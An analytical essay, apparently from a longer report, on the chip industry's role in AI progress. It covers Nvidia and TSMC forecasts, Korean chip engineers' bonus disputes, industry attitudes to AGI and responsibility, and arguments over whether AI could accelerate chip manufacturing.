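Liu and Wong also forecast, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that within a decade a GPU made of several chips would have more than a trillion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so the number would have to double about every 2.7 years, close to the pace of the decade before. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, announced ten days before the article came out, has 208 billion, and from that starting point the number would have to double only every 4.4 years.

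They argued that AI would need even more from the semiconductor industry to keep up its pace. Yet TSMC's capital spending fell that year. Its chairman apparently believed that chips were essential to AI but did not expect AI companies to need so many so soon.

Intel has made a similar claim with a more obvious commercial purpose, since its foundry business needs customers. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs that business, said in the abstract of a talk titled *The Race to A Trillion* that the industry could together "unlock the next frontier of AI", and predicted that businesses with access to advanced chips and power would dominate.

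### Jensen Huang's AI factories

Jensen Huang calls a data centre full of Nvidia's products an AI factory. In Nvidia's results for the quarter ending April 2024, he said that companies and countries were building these factories "to produce a new commodity: artificial intelligence." An ordinary data centre stores files and runs many different programs, while an AI factory, as Huang describes it, takes in electricity and data and produces the tokens that make up a model's answers.

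The comparison changes how a buyer might judge the price of a chip. Suppose a company has a one-gigawatt site, can't get more power, and earns $10 billion a year selling tokens. Chips that produce 1.5 times as many tokens for the same electricity would raise its annual revenue to $15 billion, and if they last four years, the company earns an extra $20 billion. It could therefore pay a great deal for them even if its old chips still worked, whereas a buyer who thinks of computers as an office expense would keep the old ones.

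The arithmetic depends on people buying 50% more tokens at the same price. A factory owner can lose money even with excellent machinery if the product becomes cheap, as memory makers have several times. Huang's factory comparison has some basis, because AI companies do sell tokens and many are short of power. But he sells the machinery, and the comparison makes buying more of it look like ordinary industrial investment.

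Huang's ambitions for AI also give Nvidia a reason to hurry its suppliers. In November 2024, the head of SK Group said that Huang had asked SK Hynix to deliver HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, six months early (Fortune, 2024). The request gave the engineers developing HBM4 a new deadline.

### Problems, deadlines and long hours

Engineers looking back on their careers usually talk about the problem they were trying to solve. Federico Faggin, who led the design of Intel's first microprocessor, signed the chip with his initials in 1971. The journalist Tracy Kidder followed a team building a minicomputer at Data General for *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981). The engineers compared their work to pinball, where the prize for winning is another game, and they worked very long hours in the hope of getting to build the next machine.

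Accounts like these come mostly from people who succeeded, and who may remember the technical problems better than the exhaustion. Their employers no longer need to keep details of such old chips secret. Engineers working today have signed confidentiality agreements, so they can't say much about the technical problems, even if they enjoy those most. They can talk more freely about pay and hours, which reporters ask about.

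The hours are long partly because the machines are so expensive. An EUV machine costs about $340 million, which over five years comes to $7,800 an hour, even when it is idle. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, liked to explain Taiwan's advantage by saying that if a machine breaks down at 1 a.m., an American fab will repair it the next day, while a Taiwanese engineer will have it fixed at 2 a.m. In 2014 TSMC put several hundred researchers on round-the-clock shifts to speed up its 10nm process. When American employees complained about the hours in 2023, Liu replied that people unwilling to work shifts should not enter the industry, and that the job required a passion for semiconductors, not just an interest in the wages.

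In 2025 the news site Rest of World interviewed ten current and former Samsung engineers, some of whom described what happens when that passion runs out. According to SamMobile (2025), which reported on the interviews, a chip designer named Han Ki-bak had seen a colleague collapse in the office after many late nights. Han, who was still working through the night, said "I feel like I'm going to die" and complained that each engineer now had to cover two or three parts of a design instead of one.

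Ten people, several of whom had already left, can't represent Samsung's tens of thousands of chip workers, but some of their criticism matches what management was saying. In August 2024 the head of the chip business, Jun Young-hyun, warned staff in a memo of a "vicious cycle" if the company didn't change its workplace culture. *Samsung chips boss warns that firm risks getting caught in 'vicious cycle'* (Lee, 2024) gives the reason as "hiding or avoiding problems". Jun had an interest in blaming habits that predated his appointment, but executives don't normally criticize their own divisions this way. Wccftech reports that former employees told a Korean newspaper they had left because the culture discouraged innovation and risk-taking.

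It is hard to tell how much national duty matters to engineers. People in Taiwan call TSMC the sacred mountain that protects the nation, and working there carries prestige. In July 2026, a South Korean court barred two former Samsung chip workers from working at SK Hynix for 18 months, partly because the law treats chips as a core national technology. But SK Hynix is also Korean, so the ruling protected Samsung more obviously than the country. Some engineers have left Samsung for the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, a move Koreans once considered shameful. Reuters found that even in China's effort to build an EUV machine, which looks like the industry's most patriotic project, recruits from abroad were offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, or at least $420,000.

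### Dividing the memory profits

The best-documented motive is money, because the memory boom produced so much of it and workers fought publicly over their share. In 2025 SK Hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into a bonus pool each year for ten years. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expected a profit of 250 trillion won for 2026. The pool would then be 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 employees. *With Nvidia and TSMC on the offensive, how can Samsung attract engineers?*, a Korean article from August 2025, puts TSMC's average compensation for 2023 at 86 million won, about an eighth as much. The two years are not closely comparable, though, because 2023 was a bad year for chips and 2026 was an extraordinary one for memory.

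Samsung's workers wanted the same treatment. Their union asked for 15 percent of the chip business's operating profit and threatened to strike. Fortune (2026) estimated that Samsung made about a third of the world's DRAM, and that it and SK Hynix together made about two-thirds, with an even larger share of HBM. A long strike could therefore have reduced the supply of AI accelerators within months. In May, Samsung agreed to pay 10.5 percent for ten years, mostly in shares that employees receive over three years.

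Because the bonus also depends on each division's results, people at the same company received very different amounts. The first three figures come from 华尔街见闻's *三星芯片工程师，纷纷跳槽SK海力士*, a Chinese version of an article by Michelle Kim. The last is converted from won at the same exchange rate.

| Employer and division | Approximate bonus per person for 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| SK Hynix | $476,000 |
| Samsung, memory | $400,000 |
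| Samsung, foundry | $135,000 |
| Samsung, phones and appliances | $4,000 |

For her original article in MIT Technology Review, Kim interviewed Samsung and SK Hynix employees, who gave only surnames or false names because they feared retaliation. Lee, a Samsung foundry engineer, used to stay late to do projects well but now went home on time to work on an application to SK Hynix. Everyone on Lee's team of 30 except its two leaders had applied there, and one of the leaders was encouraging them to go. Choi, another engineer, who had been getting glowing reviews for years, said there was always more to do beyond the basic duties, but "there's no point in doing it."

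Both had apparently worked hard for much less money before the boom. Then people with similar skills, in another division or across town, were about to receive several times as much. So the bonuses may be better evidence that unfair pay destroys motivation than that high pay creates it.

*Over 80% Of Samsung Foundry Workers Are Planning To Leave* (Saleem, 2026) reports that 81.5 percent of foundry respondents to a June survey by Samsung's union wanted to leave. The survey came only weeks after the May bonus deal, and members unhappy with the deal were probably the most likely to respond. Far fewer had left. The union's chief said in April that just over 200 members had moved to SK Hynix in four months. SK Hynix had rejected both Lee and a colleague with eight years' experience when they applied for entry-level jobs.

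Even a modest number of departures could affect AI memory. The logic chip at the bottom of each HBM4 stack needs an advanced foundry process. Samsung can make this chip itself, while SK Hynix buys it from TSMC. Park Jun-young, who worked at Samsung for ten years and now studies the industry at the Industrial Anthropology Laboratory, a research institute, told Kim that Samsung could lose this advantage if its foundry engineers kept leaving.

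Samsung's phone and appliance workers had a different complaint. Their division pays more for memory when prices rise, so part of the chip division's record profit comes out of their own results. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the device division's operating profit fell from 8 trillion won to 2.1 trillion in the first half of the year, while the chip division made 142.9 trillion. Samsung answered that rewards should depend on results. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, pointed out that the device business had supported the chip business through earlier losses, and that a downturn could reverse their positions again.

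SK Hynix then tried to change its agreement after only a year. In August 2026 management proposed to pay 60 percent of the bonus in shares instead of cash. Workers rejected this by 25 votes out of 15,045, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix union members reject wage agreement in vote* (2026). The company held about 60 briefings for staff and offered half in cash and half in shares (권 and 황, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*). In September, 57 percent voted for the new version. Some employees had founded another union to defend cash payment, but interest faded once the bonus was settled, and membership fell from 3,500 in early August to 2,983 in November (강, 2026, *SK하이닉스 통합노조, 과반 목표 '흔들'···임협 이후 이탈 가속*).

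*SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that some shareholders also sued SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, arguing that a bonus tied to operating profit needed their approval. *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times, quotes Barclays economist Bumki Son, who called such deals almost "a free option" for workers. Employees share the profits in good years, and Korean law makes it hard to dismiss them in bad ones. SK Hynix's employees do bear a little of the risk, because the company can defer up to 3 percent of wages when it makes a loss, and any shares they own can lose value. An employee who holds 350 million won of SK Hynix stock has a strong personal interest in AI companies continuing to buy memory.

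Unions at other companies soon made similar demands. At Micron in Taiwan, the union turned down a one-off cash payment of up to NT$1 million and asked for 15 percent of the company's worldwide operating profit. AI made these sums possible, but none of the engineers Kim quotes cites interest in AI as a reason for working or fear of it as a reason for leaving.

### What people in the industry believe about AGI

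Nobody seems to have published a survey of what chip engineers think about AGI, though AI researchers have been surveyed. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. In the chip industry, Samsung's union has asked its members about changing jobs, and workforce studies cover vacancies, but on AGI there are only individual statements, mostly from executives and founders, who disagree widely.

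Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, is the most enthusiastic. SoftBank owns most of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every phone. In June 2024 Son told shareholders that AI would be 10,000 times as clever as people within ten years, and that he had been born to bring this about. Faggin is near the other extreme. He worked on neural-network chips with Carver Mead in the 1980s, and later came to believe that computers can never be conscious and that real intelligence requires consciousness. His view wouldn't rule out AGI, if AGI means AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do, because a machine could do that work without being conscious.

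At Stanford in March 2024, Jensen Huang said AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI means passing any test a person can pass. On other definitions, he said, it could take much longer, because scientists don't agree on how the human mind works. TSMC's leaders rarely discuss AGI in public. On the July 2026 call, Wendell Huang listed AI alongside 5G and high-performance computing as the megatrends behind demand. Liu and Wong came closer to discussing AGI when they called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a first glimpse of how computing might one day overtake human-level intelligence, but they looked forward to a "digital assistant to all human endeavors."

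Leaders of AI labs talk about AI very differently from people in chipmaking. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters that he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

Part of the gap must come from who joins each industry. Someone who thinks AGI is close and important has an obvious reason to apply to an AI lab. A chemist who develops light-sensitive coatings has usually spent a career on a problem worth solving whether or not AGI ever arrives. The two industries also address different audiences. A lab raises money by persuading investors that AI will soon be enormously valuable, while a chipmaker's shareholders remember earlier gluts and like to hear that management is careful. Even if Wei and Amodei privately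 held the same view, they would have reasons to talk about it differently. So Wei's nervousness about spending is poor evidence that he doubts AGI, especially since a chief executive could expect it in 2035 and still worry about empty fabs in 2029.

A firm's investment decisions are in one respect better evidence of its beliefs than its executives' speeches, because they cost money. Dylan Patel interprets the shortfall in capacity as a sign that chipmakers don't believe in AGI, but fear of idle fabs also explains much of it. Wei told reporters in June 2024 that Sam Altman was too aggressive to believe. He was talking about Altman's plans for 36 new fabs, which someone could find implausible without having any opinion about machine intelligence.

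Some writers about the industry see chips as a step towards something beyond people. Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think*, a magazine essay celebrating chip manufacturing, begins with the idea that humans may be "just the bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The essay treats Moore's law and the scaling laws of AI as one development, which gives the people in fabs a grand role in history. A few chip engineers also write about AGI on forums for people concerned with AI safety. But anyone who posts there already takes the subject seriously, so their posts can't show how common that interest is among their colleagues.

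### Responsibility for what the chips do

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the heads of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML did not. Only a few people in chipmaking have said in public that they feel responsible for what AI systems do.

Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, told Bloomberg in late 2023 that he worried about people losing control of AI and wanted a way to shut systems down. Pat Gelsinger has long argued that technology is neutral and that people must shape it for good. A few months after leaving Intel, he joined Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, and helped launch a test of how well AI models' answers support human flourishing.

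Nvidia rejected one way of acting on Haas's worry, which was to build controls into AI chips. In August 2025, when American lawmakers were considering such controls, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments would use them. This is a serious technical objection, but it also suits Nvidia's business, since foreign customers might not buy chips that the US government could switch off.

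Chipmakers who deny responsibility can argue that someone else would do the work. Huang made a version of this argument about China in May 2025, when he called American export controls a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese rivals. If Huawei fills every order that Nvidia has to refuse, the refusal mainly changes who profits. But Chinese chipmakers have been unable to fill all those orders because they lack EUV machines and advanced memory. The argument is weaker still for ASML or TSMC. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, no other company could supply them for years.

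An individual engineer is much easier to replace than ASML. If one process engineer at TSMC resigned over AI, the company would hire another, and the world's compute would barely change. In Korea, a skilled engineer who leaves may not be replaced, because the country's chip industry association expects a shortage of 54,000 workers by 2031, or 18 percent of the roughly 304,000 needed. Samsung and SK Hynix don't treat engineers as interchangeable. Samsung argued in court that it needed protection from losing two people, and SK Hynix pays bonuses of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

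In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, using an invented chemist called George. George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them, and he knows that if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences counted, he should accept and work slowly. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility a person has for what he himself does. Many chip engineers would answer that an accelerator is nothing like a chemical weapon, because the same chip can help to find a drug or write a fraudulent email, and refusing to make it would prevent both.

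Chipmakers also say in their defence that they are far removed from how their chips are used. Makers of ordinary chips have used this argument before. In 2024 US senators asked Intel, AMD, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments why their products were still being found in Russian weapons. The companies answered that they had stopped selling to Russia, and that smugglers bought the parts through chains of distributors. Texas Instruments sells tens of billions of chips a year, many for less than a dollar, and can't track each one.

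Advanced accelerators are easier to track. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and most go to a few large companies. TSMC inspects American data-centre sites, so it knows a good deal about where its chips end up. It can still be deceived. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made die inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, the Chinese designer that had ordered matching dies. It could act quickly once it knew, but it was enforcing an American export control. Nothing suggests that TSMC has ever refused an AI customer because of what the customer's models might do.

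Liu and Wong's complaint about credit makes the distance argument harder to defend. If chipmakers deserve more credit because AI's benefits would have been impossible without them, the same reasoning links them to its harms. Chipmakers could reply that blame requires more than credit does, since it usually depends on whether a person could foresee the harm and had some reasonable way to prevent it. That reply works well for a process engineer in Tainan, who has little information and no say over customers, but it is weaker for a company that inspects its customers' data centres and decides who gets scarce wafers.

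Workers could in principle raise the question themselves, as Google employees did in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse. Chip workers showed that they have at least as much power when a vote decided by a margin of 25 sent SK Hynix's management back to negotiations. So far they have used that power to bargain over pay, whereas Hyundai's car workers, in the same summer as the SK Hynix vote, demanded a veto over humanoid robots in their factories.

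## Whether AI can speed up chipmaking

People in chipmaking mostly talk about AI as a source of orders, but AI could also do some of their work. If AI designed better chips and built more of them, those chips could train better AI, which would improve and expand chipmaking further. Some researchers think this loop could make computing power grow faster than ever before. An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States disagrees and expects even very capable AI to add only a few percentage points to the industry's growth.

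### Better chips and more chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate chip technology from chip production. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over all the thinking that researchers and designers do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running fabs. (They describe a software loop too, which needs no new chips.)

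Better technology can spread fairly quickly. A fab can start making a new chip design within weeks, although it may take a year to produce as many chips as already exist. An improved lithography machine takes longer, because somebody has to build and install it. Expanding production takes years, because it requires new fabs.

Whether the technology loop speeds up depends on how much chips improve each time the total research on them doubles. Suppose AI researchers double that total in a year. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If chips now provide twice as much computing per dollar, the same budget runs twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling also takes a year. If chips provide four times as much, the next doubling takes half a year, and if they improve fourfold again, the one after that takes three months.

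Historically, the returns to hardware research look high enough for AI to speed up chipmaking. Davidson and colleagues cite data suggesting that each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of price-performance, the calculation speed a dollar buys. The figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* give a similar ratio, although people usually cite that study as evidence of diminishing returns. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled almost 19 times.

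The weakness is that the research money also paid for test wafers, machines and clean-room time. AI could multiply the amount of thinking done without adding any of those. Davidson and colleagues accept that the ratio is lower for thinking alone, but expect it to stay above one. They give the chip-technology loop about a 65 percent chance of accelerating by itself and the production loop about 80 percent. They call these estimates very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

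### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the strongest published case for a sharp acceleration in production. Damon Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots.

Today a country can't grow very fast by building more factories, because it would run out of people to work in them. Binder points out that robots would remove this limit. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour saves about $5,000 a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy could then reinvest most of what it makes, instead of consuming about four-fifths of it as the United States does now.

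Suppose a fully automated economy has $100 worth of factories, machines and robots, which can produce another $60 worth each year after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the economy doubles in about 14 months. Binder estimated the growth rate of such an economy from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), his longer technical analysis, puts the rate at 0.56 a year with today's operating hours and 0.79 if factories run day and night, as in wartime. Neither figure assumes any new technology beyond the automation itself.

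Factories take time to build, so he also calculated how much the construction time would slow this down. The table shows his wartime rates as doubling times.

| Average wait before equipment is useful | Buildings useful at once | Buildings useful after half a year | Buildings useful after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Half a year | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

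Fabs are slower than this. But when equipment and buildings have the same wait, a simple formula comes close to Binder's results, and it works for longer waits too:

growth rate = 0.79 × e^(−growth rate × average wait in years)

A fab takes three to five years to reach full output. Its owner buys most of the machines late in that period, so the average delay between spending a dollar and getting output from it might be two years. If the whole economy had that delay, the formula would give a growth rate of 0.37 per year, which means doubling in just under two years. Long lead times therefore can't rule out fast growth by themselves. A four-year construction time delays the extra output, but a company with enough machines and workers could start ten fabs at once.

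Readers of the analysis disagreed about whether there would be enough machines. One thought that doubling leading-edge chip production would plausibly be the main bottleneck, and doubted that spending could make up for the long lead times in such a complex industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip sector could compensate for slow deliveries. He conceded that he hadn't looked at chips in detail, and that a bottleneck within a larger sector might not show up in his tables. That seems a real gap, because a table of 400 industries can't show that one company in Oberkochen makes the mirrors for every EUV machine.

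Another reader suggested that scaling up EUV lithography might be hard, but that making more chips on older nodes would be quite feasible. That would help Binder's economy, since many robots could run on older chips. It helps less with the original loop, because training better AI takes enormous amounts of compute, and older chips need more silicon and electricity to do the same work. Data centres make up only 0.5 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. That is enough to replace human workers if an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain, but AI companies might want far more computing power than that.

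AI compute is already growing faster than Binder's economy would. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, partly through better chips and partly because AI companies took wafers and memory from other buyers. Full automation could sustain rapid growth after those sources of growth run out.

### The argument from a Samsung fab

The Samsung engineer, who has spent more than three years building AI for chip factories, replied to this kind of argument online in a personal capacity. The engineer imagines that AGI, defined as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, arrives tomorrow. The industry association SEMI projects that leading-edge capacity (7nm and below) will grow 14 percent a year. The engineer expects AGI to raise that rate to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two to three years, and to raise growth in all chip capacity from 7 percent to about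 9 percent.

The post accepts that office work would no longer be a constraint. AI could find the causes of defects, plan construction and train technicians much faster than people do. But the remaining steps would take nearly as long as before.

ASML makes about 65 EUV lithography machines a year (the post also gives 65 a quarter, which is wrong), and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. Even if AI finished all of ASML's design and planning overnight, its suppliers would still have to grind optics and make precision parts, and they would need time to expand.

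Building a fab takes from about 18 months in Taiwan to 38 in the United States. The engineer thinks AI could cut three to six months from that through better scheduling. But crews can't install machines before the building is ready, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear.

The fab then has to raise its yield, which has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge. Process steps affect each other in ways that engineers don't fully understand, so a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. Some failures appear only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. Engineers have to make more wafers to find out whether a correction works. Production takes 12 to 20 weeks, depending on the chip's complexity, and testing and packaging take another six, according to *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act* (Rinehart and Kirchhoff, 2023).

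Amdahl's rule about computers with many cores also applies here. Suppose each round of learning takes 16 weeks in the fab and four weeks of analysis. If AI cut the analysis time to zero, learning would be 25 percent faster, and any further speedup would require changing what happens during the 16 weeks in the fab. Real fabs, though, start wafers every day, before earlier experiments have finished, and engineers can send test wafers through only part of the process. Better analysis could let them run more experiments in parallel and learn more from each.

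The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident about the bottlenecks but describes the 20 to 30 percent increase as "ultimately a guess", and does not derive it from the delays. The estimate is also narrower in scope than the engineer's opening question, which is about the next decade. The engineer's and Binder's forecasts for the first few years are not so far apart. Binder expects electricity generation, one of the slowest sectors to expand, to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, which is growth of 19 percent a year, and only two years to double again.

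### What would change the engineer's mind

The post ends with several developments that would count against its argument. One is ASML increasing its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's plan to grow 30 percent a year would bring output to about 110 machines in 2028, only a third of the way to 200.

However, the same plan casts doubt on the 14 percent baseline. With 275 machines in use at the start of 2026, ASML's deliveries would increase the total by about 25 percent a year through 2028. That is faster than the engineer's forecast for leading-edge capacity with AGI, and ASML is doing it because customers placed orders. The two measures differ because newer nodes need more EUV passes per wafer and memory makers take some of the machines. Even so, the engineer's forecast of the overall growth rate now looks too low, though the engineer could still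 be right about the size of AI's contribution. If AI raised the 25 percent growth rate by 20 to 30 percent of its value, capacity would grow by 30 to 33 percent a year.

The engineer also asked for historical examples of automation that eliminated physical trial and error. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at a related question, how much a sudden increase in demand can speed up production with ordinary human workers. In the most comparable cases, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, growth rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Multiplying 14 percent growth by those factors gives 20 to 31 percent a year. It would be odd if AGI and strong demand together achieved less than demand has achieved alone, although drones are much easier to make than 3nm chips.

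The engineer would reconsider if AGI found a way for concrete to reach full strength in hours instead of about a month. This is a poor test of whether AI can speed up chipmaking, because saving a few weeks would hardly matter on a project that takes 18 to 38 months.

A new kind of lithography that could replace EUV would matter a great deal. AI might well invent one, but manufacturers would then have to make it reliable, which took ASML five to seven years with EUV.

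Some of the dispute is about how far extra labour can replace machines. In an online discussion of whether chipmaking could limit AI's growth, one participant noted that labour accounts for only 20 to 30 percent of a modern fab's cost, so it can't be the main bottleneck. Another replied that the cost share doesn't show this, and used a standard formula from economics:

output = labour^0.25 × capital^0.75

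In this formula, labour always receives 25 percent of the income, however scarce or plentiful it is. Ten times the labour with the same machines would raise output by 78 percent, and a hundred times the labour would triple it.

The formula is too optimistic for an existing fab. If EUV machines already run 90 percent of the time, as Dylan Patel assumes, even perfect maintenance could raise their output by only 11 percent. Improving yield could help more. If AI raised the yield of a large accelerator die from 70 to 85 percent, each wafer would provide 21 percent more working chips. The engineer's forecast leaves this out because it measures capacity in wafers. But a fab can make that gain only once on each product, since yield can't exceed 100 percent. The formula is more plausible over a decade, because engineers would have time to design faster machines and new ways to make their parts.

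Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025) that a shortage of skilled people is the limit on growth in AI chip manufacturing. The Samsung engineer disagrees, at least about technicians, because they can finish a basic course in eight to ten weeks and qualify fully in about two years. If Negele and colleagues are right, AGI should help more than the engineer expects, because it would supply much of the missing skill. Their upper limit on computing power is also so high that it rules out very little. They think manufacturing is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034, about as many as 30 trillion H100s could do in a year.

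### Simulation instead of test wafers

The engineer thinks AI could replace physical wafer runs only with an essentially perfect simulation of nanometre-scale physics, and doesn't see a plausible way to get one. Chips vary in ways that are hard to predict. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* explains that every transistor on a chip needs a slightly different voltage to switch, and that two chips of the same design use different amounts of power. Nvidia ships all its A100 and H100 chips with about 10 percent of the circuitry switched off to allow for defects. A useful simulator would have to predict the whole range of results, including faults that nobody has seen before.

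A simulator doesn't have to be perfect to save time. Suppose a new process needs six rounds of full wafer runs at three months each, or 18 months. If a simulator ruled out enough bad ideas to avoid two of those rounds, the fab would be ready six months earlier. Engineers would still use the remaining four to find what the simulator had missed.

Chipmakers already use simulation in lithography. Light bends around the features of a mask, so engineers calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print the right shape. Nvidia said in 2023 that its software could do these calculations 40 times as fast on GPUs, cutting the work for one mask from two weeks to overnight. It later said that generative AI had doubled that speed. Nvidia sells the GPUs, so it has an interest in these figures, but TSMC has put the software into production. Most of the speedup came from faster hardware rather than AI,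 and saving two weeks per mask does not shorten the months that a wafer spends in the fab.

### Robots inside and outside the fab

The engineer considers humanoid robots extremely unlikely within ten years, but bases this largely on the opinion of one robotics professor, which is weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, although these robots could do far less than a person.

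The other claim, that even working robots wouldn't help a fab much, is much better supported. Automated systems already carry and process the wafers in leading-edge fabs, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. A repair robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test it for months before relying on it. The engineer guesses that perfectly reliable robots would raise output by less than 1 percent, through less scrap and better yield.

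This has little bearing on tasks for which skilled workers are scarce, such as Zeiss's production of EUV mirrors. Robots that could do that work or assemble lithography machines would ease a shortage that limits every leading-edge fab, and construction robots could help build the fabs.

*The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI might expand industry, argues that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, even before capable robots exist. A tenfold increase seems implausible in a fab where machines do nearly all the work. AI could more plausibly teach a new employee in months what an experienced optics technician learned over years, if someone has recorded what the technician knows.

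### Decades of feedback without an explosion

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a contest for essays on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). In an entry written from the perspective of the semiconductor industry, the author observed that the industry had used improved hardware in its own work for decades and had grown faster than the world economy, but without explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

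An H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many to design by hand, so engineers need powerful computers to arrange the circuits, check them and calculate the masks. Better computers seem to have mostly helped engineers cope with harder problems, and the industry still had to keep adding researchers.

The essay describes two ways in which AI might become very capable without transforming the world quickly. In one, companies don't earn enough from AI to keep paying for research. In the other, AI progress does little to speed up the other things AI research depends on, such as chips. The author also argues that large industries are not limited by ideas in the way basic research may be, and that specialised hardware makes it hard to move resources quickly to new uses. For example, a fab may be full of machines tuned for one process.

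The strength of this evidence depends on how completely AI replaces people. Computers took over some of the work of chip design, while human engineers did the rest and their numbers grew slowly. The author acknowledges that AI could differ from those computers in how well it substitutes for labour, and Binder's whole argument depends on that difference. The record is therefore good evidence that better tools alone don't cause an explosion, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do every job. Even with such AI, chipmaking would still need machines and test wafers.

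### Measured gains so far

Chip designers have used AI longer than most others in the industry, with some impressive results on narrow tasks. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program later named AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. For Trillium, a later TPU, Google said AlphaChip's layouts needed about 6 percent less wiring than its engineers' layouts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software often did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had not trained the program properly before testing it.

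Nvidia researchers used AI to design adders, the circuits that add numbers. These were up to 25 percent smaller than equally fast ones designed with standard software. The H100 generation contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. Even if each had 10,000 transistors, together they would make up less than 0.2 percent of an H100, so they can't have changed the chip's size or speed much. Bill Dally said in 2022 that AI could redraw most of Nvidia's library of basic circuits for a new process in a few days on a couple of GPUs, a job that used to take about ten people most of a year.

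Synopsys, which sells AI design software, advertises up to 25 percent lower power and more than three times the productivity. These are a vendor's best cases and may not be typical. None of these companies has published how much sooner a complete accelerator reached customers because of AI, which is the number that matters most for the feedback argument. Faster design would still be valuable, because if a chip takes two years to design and AI halves that, its improvements arrive a year earlier without any new fab.

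The clearest figure for manufacturing comes from C.C. Wei, who told analysts in January 2026 that AI had improved productivity in TSMC's fabs by "1% or 2%" and that the gain was free. He didn't say how TSMC measured it or over what period. He was answering a question about whether demand for AI was real, which gave him a reason to mention any benefit. On 2025 sales of $122 billion, 1 or 2 percent more output would be worth $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion a year. That would be a good return for TSMC, but it would add little to the world's supply of compute. The number of EUV machines is growing 25 percent a year, so a 2 percent gain equals about one month of that growth.

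## How far chip supply has set the pace of AI

A lab that stopped buying chips could still train better models next year, because its researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. How much a chip shortage slows AI therefore depends on how much of AI's progress comes from adding chips. Nobody can measure that share directly, because labs keep the size of most training runs secret, but published estimates give a rough answer.

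### More money, cheaper chips and better algorithms

The usual starting point is an identity with three factors:

effective training compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending here means the cost of one training run, and price-performance means how much calculation each dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency triples if researchers find a method that reaches the same ability with a third of the operations. Effective compute is the number of operations a lab would have needed to reach the same ability with the old method.

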